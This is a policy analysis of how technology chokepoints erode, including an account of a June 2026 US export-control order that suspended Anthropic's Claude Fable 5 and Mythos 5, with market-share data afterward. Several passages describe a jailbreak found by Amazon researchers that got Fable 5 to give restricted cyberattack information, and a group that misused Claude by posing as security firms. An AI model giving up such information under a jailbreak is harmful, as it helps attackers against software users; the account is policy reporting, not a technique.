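In 2007 the United States tried to reassure other countries by announcing that its next generation of GPS satellites would not have the feature that added errors. *Sovereign by necessity?* cites Galileo as evidence that such assurances never fully convince even friends. But the announcement came five years after Europe had committed its money to Galileo, which weakens the example.

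Most new phones can now receive signals from several of these satellite navigation systems. Few users have left GPS, but a threat to switch it off has lost most of its force against civilians. The United States kept more military leverage because, under a 2004 agreement, Europe chose frequencies for Galileo's open signal that let the United States jam it in a war zone without disturbing GPS's military signal.

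### Commercial satellites

After Chinese rockets carrying American-built satellites failed in 1995 and 1996, two American companies gave advice that Congress feared could improve Chinese missiles. Congress then put commercial satellites under the same export rules as weapons, starting in March 1999. This effectively stopped American satellites, and foreign satellites with American parts, from flying on Chinese rockets. It also slowed sales to allies, because an American company could need a license even to discuss technical details with a European customer or insurer.

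A French manufacturer, now called Thales Alenia Space, began offering satellites advertised as free of controlled American parts. A Chinese rocket launched one of the first, Apstar 6, in April 2005, about six years after the rules changed. Europe developed these satellites much faster than Galileo because it already had experienced satellite makers, who only had to replace certain components in their existing designs.

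Thales Alenia had not replaced the American parts in its satellites as completely as its advertising suggested. In 2013 an American supplier agreed to pay $8 million after the State Department found that it had sold controlled parts without the right licenses, some of which had ended up in these satellites. Thales Alenia gave up the product line. The United States still had control over small components after it had lost much of its lead in whole satellites.

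Estimates of how far the American share of commercial satellite manufacturing fell differ greatly. One often-quoted estimate is a drop from 83 percent before the new rules to 50 percent some years later. Another is a drop from 73 percent in 1995 to 25 percent in 2005, but that period starts four years before the new rules. Customers order only about twenty large communications satellites in a typical year, so a few contracts can move the share by several points. The end of the telecommunications boom also reduced orders after 2000.

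On Clayton and colleagues' curve relating market share to leverage, a fall in market share from 83 to 50 percent destroys about 61 percent of a state's leverage, and a fall from 73 to 25 percent destroys about 78 percent. Both figures overstate the loss if many European satellites still contained American parts that Washington could withhold.

Estimates of lost sales disagree even more. An American industry association blamed the rules for $21 billion in lost revenue between 1999 and 2009, or about $2 billion a year. A later Commerce Department survey found losses of roughly $1 billion to $2 billion over the four years from 2009 to 2012. The industry was campaigning to relax the rules, while the survey covered a period when buyers who disliked them had already turned to other suppliers. Congress allowed the rules to be relaxed in 2013, and most commercial satellites returned to the ordinary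 export rules in November 2014, but the ban on Chinese launches remained.

### AI chips

In October 2022 the United States blocked sales to China of Nvidia's best AI chips and the equipment for making comparable ones. According to American Action Forum, Washington enlisted the Netherlands and Japan to restrict equipment and later extended the controls to remote cloud computing. Nvidia designed slower chips for the Chinese market, and Washington blocked several of those too.

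China's main alternative is Huawei's Ascend line. In June 2025 a senior Commerce Department official told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, when Nvidia was selling millions. Three months later, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip in 2026. Some of Huawei's earlier supply came from Taiwan. CSIS estimates that TSMC had made more than two million of the processor dies for Ascend chips, which Huawei obtained through intermediaries. China still can't buy the Dutch machines that print the finest circuits, and has trouble getting enough fast memory.

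Smuggling supplies some of the chips that China cannot buy legally. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle estimate. Chatham House reports that traders allegedly used Malaysia and Singapore as gray markets and that the business appears to be growing. Smuggling makes a ban less effective, but it also keeps Chinese developers using Nvidia's chips and software, which slows their move to domestic suppliers.

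Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 percent in four years. He had a commercial interest in looser controls, and his figure combines sales that Washington prohibited with any sales lost because Chinese customers no longer wanted chips they could still buy. Only the latter would indicate that the chokepoint was eroding.

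In January 2026, the United States began considering licenses to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China, with total sales capped at half of American volumes. According to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026), Beijing discouraged its AI developers from buying the H200 even though it was better than domestic chips. The Chinese government was willing to accept worse hardware for a while to create demand for its own manufacturers. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) adds that Beijing can approve imports selectively or require buyers to take domestic chips as well, which gives it some control over how dependent its companies become on imported chips.

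Graylin and Rosenwasser think the controls may have sped up the loss of the American lead by pushing China to build a cheaper, self-sufficient industry. Bloomfield and Gordon (2026) observe in *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them* that American chips helped Chinese developers catch up. If so, the models that Graylin and Rosenwasser cite as proof of self-sufficiency are partly evidence that chips got past the controls. China was also subsidizing its chip industry well before 2022, so it would have built some of this capacity without the controls.

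More than four years after the first controls, Chinese developers remain short of computing power, as Moonshot's suspension of new subscriptions in July 2026 suggested. The United States can still slow them, but its ability to win concessions by offering to resume chip sales has weakened more, because the offer is worth less to a Chinese government that wants its companies to refuse the chips.

### Microsoft's disputes with two customers

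In February 2025 President Trump authorized sanctions on officials of the International Criminal Court, and the government applied them to the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, replied that the company had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. The two accounts are compatible, because Microsoft acknowledged that a process involving it and the court had ended with the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. Microsoft did not say publicly who decided to disconnect him.

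In October the court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a package from a company owned by the German government. It decided this within about five months of the report on Khan's email, but moving all of its roughly 1,800 workstations would take longer.

In July 2025, Microsoft cut off email and other tools for Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner 49 percent owned by Russia's Rosneft, a few days after the EU sanctioned the refiner. Nayara sued in Delhi, arguing that Microsoft had cut it off from its own data without notice. It said Microsoft had acted on its own reading of European law, and that neither American nor Indian law required the cutoff. Microsoft restored the services after about a week and said it was talking with the EU about continuing them. By then Nayara had moved its email to Rediff, an Indian provider.

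Both customers found working email within days because any email provider can exchange messages with any other. Replacing shared documents, meetings and the software built around them takes more effort, but an organization can do it without waiting for anyone else.

These two customers are far too small to have weakened Microsoft's position by themselves, and some European governments were already leaving. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein had decided in 2024 to move about 30,000 workstations away from Microsoft. The disputes gave such plans a concrete justification and may have mattered more for public bodies that had not yet decided whether to leave.

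Microsoft had tried to prevent this reaction. In April 2025 it promised to contest in court any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe, and to store backup copies of its code in Switzerland. A lawsuit may delay a cutoff, but an American company that loses must still obey the order.

### Which chokepoints eroded fastest

These cases are famous partly because something dramatic happened, and each had several causes. They are more useful for understanding how chokepoints erode than for estimating how often that happens.

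| Chokepoint | Network effect | Cost of a substitute | Who faced the denial | Time to an alternative | Leverage lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar payments | Strong | High, because many banks must move together | Adversaries | CIPS opened in 2015 and still relies partly on SWIFT | Little, except in trade with China |
| GPS | Weak for users | More than €10 billion for Galileo | No ally, but all users were exposed | About 17 years for Galileo, 26 for BeiDou | Most of it in civilian use |
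| Commercial satellites | Weak | Moderate, because rival makers existed | China, with delays for allies | About 6 years | Perhaps more than half |
| AI chips | Moderate, through Nvidia's software | Very high | An adversary | Still incomplete after 4 years | Some |
| Office software | Weak for email, moderate for shared work | Low for one organization | A court in an allied country and a company in a partner country | Days to months | Very little so far |

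How often a state used its chokepoint does not reliably predict how much leverage it lost. The United States used financial sanctions repeatedly and kept most of its power over payments. It lost most of its civilian leverage from GPS even though it never cut off an ally. The main difference was how much users had to give up to use an alternative. A bank that left the dollar system lost its connections to other banks, but a phone maker could add Galileo and keep GPS.

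Chokepoints eroded fastest where users could switch independently and a supplier with most of the necessary skills already existed. Both conditions held for satellite buyers and Microsoft's customers. Users of satellite navigation could also switch easily, but they had no alternative, so almost all of the delay was the time needed to build one. It then spread as people bought new phones.

Adversaries have the strongest motive to leave, but allies can find it easier. China and Russia both spent heavily on leaving, but the controls that drive an adversary away also deny it the tools to build a substitute, as with chipmaking equipment. Allies have wealthy governments and capable companies, and they can buy what they need on the open market. When Washington's rules inconvenienced them, as with satellites, they could build a rival product in a few years. But INSTEX failed despite the backing of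 three rich governments because the United States could still punish the companies that used it.

Frontier AI shares most of the features that made chokepoints erode quickly. Customers can switch without waiting for others to do the same, capable substitutes are only months behind the frontier, and many customers are in allied countries where they can buy from anyone. A company can keep two models ready, much as a phone receives two navigation signals. Where the weights are public, a substitute costs almost nothing to copy. *Sovereign by necessity?* compares this with strong encryption, whose export the United States tried to restrict in the 1990s. The knowledge spread through academic papers and open-source software, and the government had largely dismantled the restrictions by 2000.

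Frontier AI differs from satellite navigation in one important way. Once Galileo could locate a phone as accurately as GPS, Europe only had to maintain the system to stay independent. A country that matches today's best AI model will be behind again within months unless it keeps paying for new ones, and it will need chips from an industry that China has not managed to replace despite enormous spending. Chips are therefore the better comparison for training frontier models and for the newest abilities, and they suggest that the chokepoint would weaken over many years. For everyday work with a good existing model, the experience of Microsoft's customers is a closer comparison, and a determined organization could leave its supplier within months.

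The US government could try to slow the move to Chinese models by penalizing companies that adopt them, as it did with companies that traded with Iran. Such penalties would be harder to enforce for open-weight models, because a company can run them on its own machines without making a payment that a bank could report.

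## The US order of June 2026 against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the US government used export controls for the first time to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use, as Nolan reported in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Although the order applied only to foreigners, Americans also lost access to the models.

### Release and shutdown

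Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards against dangerous cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of organizations in Project Glasswing, its program for defending important software.

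On Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned senior officials about Fable 5. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that got Fable 5 to give restricted information about cyberattacks. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, so the tests may not have been Amazon's own idea.

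Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in several calls with officials that the jailbreak was narrow. Accounts of the calls conflict. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he refused. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and had heard nothing beforehand about a national security threat.

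The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required "an individually-validated license" before any export or transfer of either model to another country or to any "foreign person", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). A foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the term included some of Anthropic's own staff in the United States.

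Individual licenses suit a company that ships machines to a few known buyers, but Anthropic had made Fable 5 available to hundreds of millions of people. It had no reliable way to check their nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer. Axios reported in *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

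Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, so most customers could switch to an older model from the same company. But the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned businesses in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) to look for software that called the suspended models automatically, and to check whether contracts or regulators required a review before they used a substitute.

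### How access returned

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. It exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Semafor reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) that more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies, could then use the model. Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, even though it had fewer safeguards, because the government could approve its users.

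Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to Fable 5. It blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocked more coding requests that were harmless. On 30 June Lutnick lifted the license requirement for both models. DW reported that Anthropic had agreed in return to detect and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity.

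| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The general public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | More than 100 approved US institutions |
| 1 July | The general public | Approved US organizations |

Foreign members of Project Glasswing were still waiting for Mythos 5 when Fable 5 returned. Anthropic said it was working with the government to extend access to them and to more American partners.

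### The legal power

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the main US law on exports of civilian technology with military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers it. BIS can write a general rule, usually after inviting public comment, or it can send one company a private "is informed" letter requiring the company to get a license for certain exports. The letter takes effect immediately.

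BIS had sent such letters before to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. These letters normally concern particular buyers whom officials suspect of military work, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), but the letter to Anthropic covered every foreign person.

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The first was a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a regulation that lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for finding such a risk, but it finds no precedent for using the regulation to require licenses for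 every country.

The regulation clearly fits Russian military intelligence better than it fits a British hospital. Commerce could answer that a Russian officer can pose as a British customer, as the Chinese group that misused Claude in 2025 posed as cybersecurity firms. That risk is a reason for stricter identity checks, but a weaker reason to exclude customers whose identity Anthropic already knew, such as large foreign companies with contracts.

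Four members of Congress, two Democrats and two Republicans, asked Lutnick in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) whether he had followed the act's process for identifying an emerging technology, which involves other agencies and public notice. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary license applications, but BIS does not need their approval for an "is informed" letter (S&P Global, 2026), so one department could close a worldwide service by itself.

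### Whether remote use is an export

A customer abroad who uses Fable 5 gets answers but not the model's weights. The Commerce Department could require a license for this use only if some part of it counted as an export, or as a "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner.

Past practice suggests that US export controls did not cover remote use of the two models. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS published opinions that remote use of software in the cloud is not an export if the provider does not transfer the software's source code or underlying technology. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. Rozenshtein points out that the House saw a need for the bill because the controls had not traditionally applied to online software.

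Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers whether Commerce could argue that distillation releases the technology, since a foreign developer who trains a model on Fable 5's answers gets it bit by bit. The essay finds this unconvincing because of how the rules treat ordinary software. Giving a foreigner in the United States the version of a program that a computer runs does not count as a release, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. BIS has also said that merely potential access to technology is not a release.

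Rozenshtein suggests treating the model's answers as the export instead. The regulations control information necessary to develop or use certain items, such as software for cyberattacks, and an answer containing that information clearly does reach the user. This theory could support controls on some answers, but Lutnick's letter required a license for the models themselves and did not identify which controlled items their answers would help anyone develop. The theory would also be hard to apply to a customer who uses Fable 5 to summarize contracts.

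The government's case is strongest for the weights, because they are the technology itself. A control limited to the weights would have affected Anthropic's foreign employees who work with them, including people who might have fixed the jailbreak, but it would not have affected customers.

The Treasury's sanctions law is an uncertain alternative. American sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but the law protects the exchange of "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. The Harvard essay concludes that neither system clearly authorized what Commerce did.

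No court ruled on whether the order was legal. Legion LegalTech, an American legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Anthropic publicly disputed the order but obeyed it and negotiated. A company that ignores such an order risks criminal and civil penalties, so even one with a good legal argument has reason to comply before suing, and an order of doubtful legality can make a model unavailable for weeks.

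### The AI Diffusion framework and later rules

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was more selective. It divided the world into three tiers for buying advanced AI chips. The United States and 18 close allies would have had few restrictions, most other countries would have had limits on how many chips they could buy, and countries under US arms embargoes, such as China and Russia, would have remained largely shut out. The rule also required licenses to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but did not control the use of a model through an interface.

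The tiers would have given Washington something to bargain with. The Biden administration said that a country in the middle tier could double its chip allowance by signing an agreement to align its export controls and technology security with American policy. The June 2026 order offered no such agreement and treated Germany the same as Russia.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. BIS formally removed most of the rule, including the control on model weights, only on 19 November 2026, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

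The rule BIS issued that day deals with companies that rent computing power abroad because they cannot buy the chips. A supplier now needs a license to export advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data center that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. The threshold is roughly the computing power of 750 Nvidia H100 chips. BIS also began requiring licenses to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempted many American-owned companies there.

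The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop customers from evading existing restrictions through third countries. The license requirement applies to the chips, which are plainly exports when they leave the country, so BIS did not have to claim that remote use is an export. The rule leaves the dispute over access to models unresolved, as it was in June.

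For new models, the government relies mainly on a voluntary process. An executive order of 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, invited developers to give the government access to advanced models for up to 30 days before release. It expressly did not create a licensing requirement. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners first. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at [its] disposal" if they stayed outside the process. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) therefore doubts that the process is truly voluntary.

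HSF Kramer also noticed that Anthropic had changed its privacy policy to say it may collect users' citizenship and nationality. If Anthropic collects this information widely, it could obey a future order by excluding foreigners and keeping its American customers. That would make a cutoff much less harmful to the United States.

### Why the government acted

The jailbreak is the best-documented motive for the order. Sacks and Anthropic agree that a jailbreak report led to it, and Anthropic has identified the report as Amazon's. Kessler told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. The government has not published that evaluation, and Kessler would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns.

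The danger posed by the jailbreak is much less clear. Sacks said it could make a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic said the technique had led Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic tested other models, many less capable ones found the same flaws, and all eight that it tried, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it also reported that government researchers at CAISI had tested its old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

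Hoefer, in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (2026), explains why the two sides could agree on the facts and still disagree. One test is how much a model adds to what an adversary can already do. By that test, closing Fable 5 over a task that Kimi could perform achieved very little. The other test is whether a model has a dangerous ability at all, since nobody can take the ability back after it spreads. That test could apply to nearly every frontier model, so it does not explain why the government acted against only one company.

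A possible explanation, which an administration official gave Axios, is that no other model on the market exceeded Mythos's ability. On this view, the government worried less about what Amazon had found than about what a broader jailbreak might expose. The worry was reasonable, since Anthropic itself expected someone to find one eventually. But nobody had found a broad jailbreak of Fable 5 by the time the government lifted the order.

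The evidence that a China-linked group had used the model is weak. Semafor reported, citing unnamed sources, that the government suspected such a group had already exploited the jailbreak, but Semafor could not establish the basis for this suspicion. Anthropic said that the White House had never mentioned Chinese access in their talks. According to Dawn, Lutnick's letter referred to military intelligence users in China and Russia, but only as a risk. The regulation he chose required him to assert that risk, so the letter is poor evidence that anyone had seen an intrusion.

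The third possible motive was the government's quarrel with Anthropic. Earlier in 2026, the company had refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes", because it was concerned about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products, and barred defense contractors from doing business with it. A federal judge later called these measures illegal and baseless (Michigan Public, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) described the government's record of its reasons as "slim".

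That ruling was about the Pentagon dispute, not the Commerce letter, but it makes a hostile motive more plausible because the administration had already punished the company on weak grounds. Hegseth also celebrated the June order, writing that "every passing day proves why that was the right move" to expel Anthropic from the Pentagon. Sacks denied any connection.

Other facts suggest that the government did not simply want to punish Anthropic. The order left the rest of Anthropic's models on sale, and the government lifted it within three weeks. The government also asked OpenAI, which had its own deal with the Pentagon, to limit its next release. However, OpenAI got a request before its launch, while Anthropic got an order three days after launching a model that the government had helped test. The quarrel may have made officials less patient, but no public document shows that it caused the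 order.

### Weaponization or a domestic security measure

The United States met both of Farrell and Newman's conditions for closing a hub. It had jurisdiction over Anthropic and an agency able and willing to use that jurisdiction. In their account of the internet's history, the government had no comparable way to make American companies expel foreign users. In 2026 it used a 2018 statute to make Anthropic do so in less than five hours, so the main change was in how officials were willing to read the law.

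The order also showed that the government could not cut off foreigners' access without cutting off Americans, including the people who used Mythos 5 to defend American networks. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts urged Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026). A shutdown that applies equally to Americans and foreigners fails Fishman's test of asymmetric harm, and a foreign government would have reason to doubt that Washington could sustain it.

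There is still a serious case for calling the order weaponized interdependence. A state can use the chokepoint effect against an adversary without demanding anything. Lutnick's stated purpose was to keep the models from hostile intelligence services. His letter distinguished users by nationality and left Americans' legal right to use the models intact. Foreign businesses lost a service because it ran through a company under American law, which fits the theory's account of how a hub works. Oman Observer's *Battle with Anthropic is the start of a new conflict* called the order a warning to every other country that Washington would control the switch.

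One argument against treating the order as weaponized interdependence is that it did little to weaken an adversary. Anthropic already prohibited use from China, so the new restrictions fell mostly on allies, other foreign customers and Americans. If the aim had been to pressure an ally, the US would have told that ally what it wanted, but there is no public record of any demand on a foreign state. European leaders met Trump and Amodei at the G7 summit that month but did not discuss the order, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*.

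The government made all its demands of Anthropic. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials wanted the model off the market for everyone and used export controls because they knew Anthropic could comply only by shutting it down. A journalist's post in Backlist's *New nugget in our latest story on the Anthropic Fable saga* supports this. Amodei reportedly told Lutnick, "This means we can't have the model out", and Lutnick replied, "That's the point." When the order ended, Lutnick wrote about the model as a regulator would about a product, saying the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as Enterprise AI World reported in *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

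The second reading fits the evidence better. The United States had no law that let it recall an AI model from its own market, so officials used a law about foreigners to nearly the same effect. The order was a domestic security measure with large foreign effects. It showed that the United States could deny access, but it did not test whether that power gives leverage, because the United States made no demand of any foreign government.

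The lack of a demand is not entirely reassuring for foreign customers. A government facing a threat can sometimes keep its access by meeting the demand. In June, foreign governments could do nothing to prevent or end the cutoff, because it depended on a dispute between Washington and an American company.

### The trusted-partner exemptions

The exemptions of 26 June brought the US government closer to having leverage. Until then it had closed the models to foreigners, but with an approved list it could give access to one organization and withhold it from another. A state needs that kind of choice to reward or punish anyone. The exemption also covered the approved partners' foreign employees, so Washington's approval now mattered more than nationality. A German engineer at an approved American bank could use Mythos 5, while an American at a company not on the list could not.

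Mythos 5 also gave the United States more bargaining power than Fable 5, because organizations that used it to search their own software for hidden flaws had no equal substitute. Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) that losing access to the model had weakened the cyber defenses of allies around the world. An allied government might have made concessions to regain access sooner.

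But the institutions on the list were American, and the only known conditions were about security. Nothing public suggests that Washington offered allies access in return for policy concessions, either in June or while Anthropic's foreign partners waited in July. Such an offer could have given an ally's banks Mythos 5 if the ally removed Chinese equipment from its telephone networks, for example.

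The list gave the government more influence over American developers. RUSI points out that giving the government early access can bring a company contracts and an advantage over its competitors. Developers also now know that if they refuse to cooperate, the government can close their newest model in an evening by sending a letter.

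## How customers and governments responded to the order

American leverage falls only if users move to a supplier that Washington cannot reach, or have one ready. After the June 2026 order, a European official could call for independence from American AI without funding it, or a company could test a Chinese model without using it for work, but neither step alone would reduce that leverage. The most detailed public evidence of users changing suppliers is about programmers, because some services that pass their requests to AI models publish traffic figures.

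### Traffic on OpenRouter in June

OpenRouter publishes the number of tokens each model on its service processes. *Quantitative Analysis*, a study of the suspension, grouped 446 of these models by developer and calculated each developer's share of the tokens in users' prompts. The order came on the Friday of the second week.

| Week | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | GLM-5.2 | Five Chinese developers together |
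|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 June | 19.1% | 10.5% | 3.4% | 0 | 66.8% |
| 9–15 June | 20.7% | 8.7% | 2.9% | 0 | 67.6% |
| 16–22 June | 17.7% | 7.7% | 4.3% | 4.7% | 67.2% |
| 23–29 June | 17.6% | 7.3% | 4.5% | 6.7% | 65.8% |

Anthropic's share fell by 3.1 percentage points from its peak, and *Quantitative Analysis* concludes that most of this went to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. But the peak was the week Anthropic released Fable 5. Compared with the week before the release, Anthropic's share was down only 1.5 points, and its traffic was up by more than a fifth because the whole service had grown. Google, which the order did not affect, lost 3.2 points over the same period.

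DeepSeek, MiniMax, Tencent, Xiaomi and Z.ai together had about two-thirds of the traffic both before the order and at the end of the month (last column of the table). GLM-5.2 therefore seems to have gained largely at the expense of other Chinese models. MiniMax alone lost 4.3 points between the second and fourth weeks, more than Anthropic did. Developers outside the study's list gained almost 5 points, and some of them may also be Chinese.

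The figures also overstate GLM's rise. They show it starting from zero because they cover only GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June. Its predecessor, GLM-5.1, was already processing about 63 billion tokens a day. Counting both models, GLM's share of the total rose from just under 2 percent to about 7 percent.

The daily traffic for GLM-5.1 fits the timing of Z.ai's release of GLM-5.2 much better than it fits the order. GLM-5.1 was already available when customers lost Fable 5 on a Friday evening, but over the next three days its traffic fell below its usual level, to 42 billion, 36 billion and 50 billion tokens. It jumped to 231 billion on Tuesday, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.2, and to 345 billion on Wednesday, then collapsed as users moved to the new model. The order may still have had an effect. GLM-5.1 was a poor substitute for Fable 5, so some programmers may have used Claude Opus 4.8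 for a few days and left when something better appeared.

A good, cheap model can attract users without any action by the US government. According to figures from the research organization RAND cited in *Quantitative Analysis*, Chinese models' share of the world market rose from 3 to 13 percent within two months of the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. GLM-5.2 cost about a tenth as much per token as Fable 5. The saving per task could be smaller, because GLM-5.2 used about 42,000 tokens, compared with 16,000 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

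These shares combine American and foreign users, and Americans lost Fable 5 too. An American programmer who switched to GLM-5.2 in June was replacing a missing product. A German programmer might have switched only for that reason, or might have decided never to rely on an American model again.

### OpenRouter from September to November

Chinese models were gaining on OpenRouter long before the order. Their share of its traffic rose from about 2 percent in mid-2025 to more than half by June 2026, according to Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*. One count had already put it at 61 percent in February (Gülen, 2026, *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter*). By 22 November, Chinese models had led American ones for 30 consecutive weeks, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), so that streak began in the week ending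 3 May, almost six weeks before the order.

The gap kept growing in the autumn. The table combines the November figures with September figures from Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) and October figures from Chu's *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (2026).

| Week ending | All traffic, in trillions of tokens | Leading Chinese models | Leading American models |
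|---|---|---|---|
| 13 September | 127 | 61.2 | 21.8 |
| 11 October | 172 | 86.7 | 19.0 |
| 22 November | 210 | 111.2 | 19.2 |

Traffic to the leading American models fell by about an eighth between September and November, while traffic to the Chinese models rose by more than 80 percent. The American models lost much less traffic than the Chinese models gained, so most of the Chinese growth must have been new work.

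The two national totals leave out more than a third of all traffic, apparently because they count only the most popular models. The November totals cover the top nine models, and American models had 15 percent of that traffic. Three weeks earlier, DoNews' *周Token消耗榜丨DeepSeek独占平台四分之一，三位匿名模型“转正”后走向分化* counted the top 20 and put the American share at 25 percent. The totals can also jump when a model enters or leaves the list. In the October week, the Chinese total rose by 51 percent while all traffic grew by less than 4 percent.

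Much of the Chinese traffic goes to very cheap models. One version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash handled 65 trillion tokens in the November week, almost a third of the service's total. Users also leave quickly when prices rise. When MiniMax ended the free period for its M3.1 Flash, the model's weekly traffic fell from 13.7 trillion to 6.2 trillion tokens, according to DoNews.

In the rankings after the suspension, Claude Opus 5 was ninth in mid-August, no Anthropic model was in the top ten in early September, and Claude Opus 5.5 was eighth in October. Such rankings cannot show whether foreign users had left for good.

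OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* states that its figures do not describe the whole market and exclude what customers buy directly from developers. OpenRouter is also a small marketplace. Sacra estimates that OpenRouter's annualized revenue was $140 million in July 2026. That revenue comes from fees on what customers spend, so the spending is larger. But even if customers spent 20 times that amount, the total for all developers would be $2.8 billion a year, while Anthropic alone was then earning at a rate of $65 billion a year.

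### Spending on American models

Anthropic's share of OpenRouter usage was much larger by spending than by tokens because its models are expensive. In April 2026, before the order, Anthropic accounted for 12.3 percent of tokens but 46.3 percent of estimated spending, according to Codesota's *OpenRouter trends* (2026).

The best spending figures for June come from Vercel, an American company whose AI Gateway passes requests from finished applications to AI developers. Anthropic received 61 percent of spending there in June, down from 65 percent in May but about the same as in April, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026). Total spending on the service grew by 27 percent in June, so spending on Anthropic's models still rose by about 19 percent. Vercel values tokens at list prices, and its June figures include eleven days before the order.

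Anthropic's share of spending fell by 4 percentage points while OpenAI's rose by 2.8, so much of the money that left Anthropic may have gone to another company subject to American orders. The four largest American developers received 95 percent of spending in June. Four Chinese developers of open-weight models received less than 4 percent, although they handled 29 percent of the tokens.

Programmers evidently gave Chinese models much of their routine work and kept paying American companies for work where mistakes have serious consequences. Anthropic received at least 72 percent of spending on coding agents and internal business tasks. Washington has the most leverage over tasks for which American models have no good substitute, and there is little sign in these figures that customers moved those tasks to Chinese models.

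Anthropic's lead narrowed later in the year. On 30 November, OpenRouter customers spent more on Google's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026). That figure covers one day on one service, and Google is also an American company.

### Anthropic's revenue

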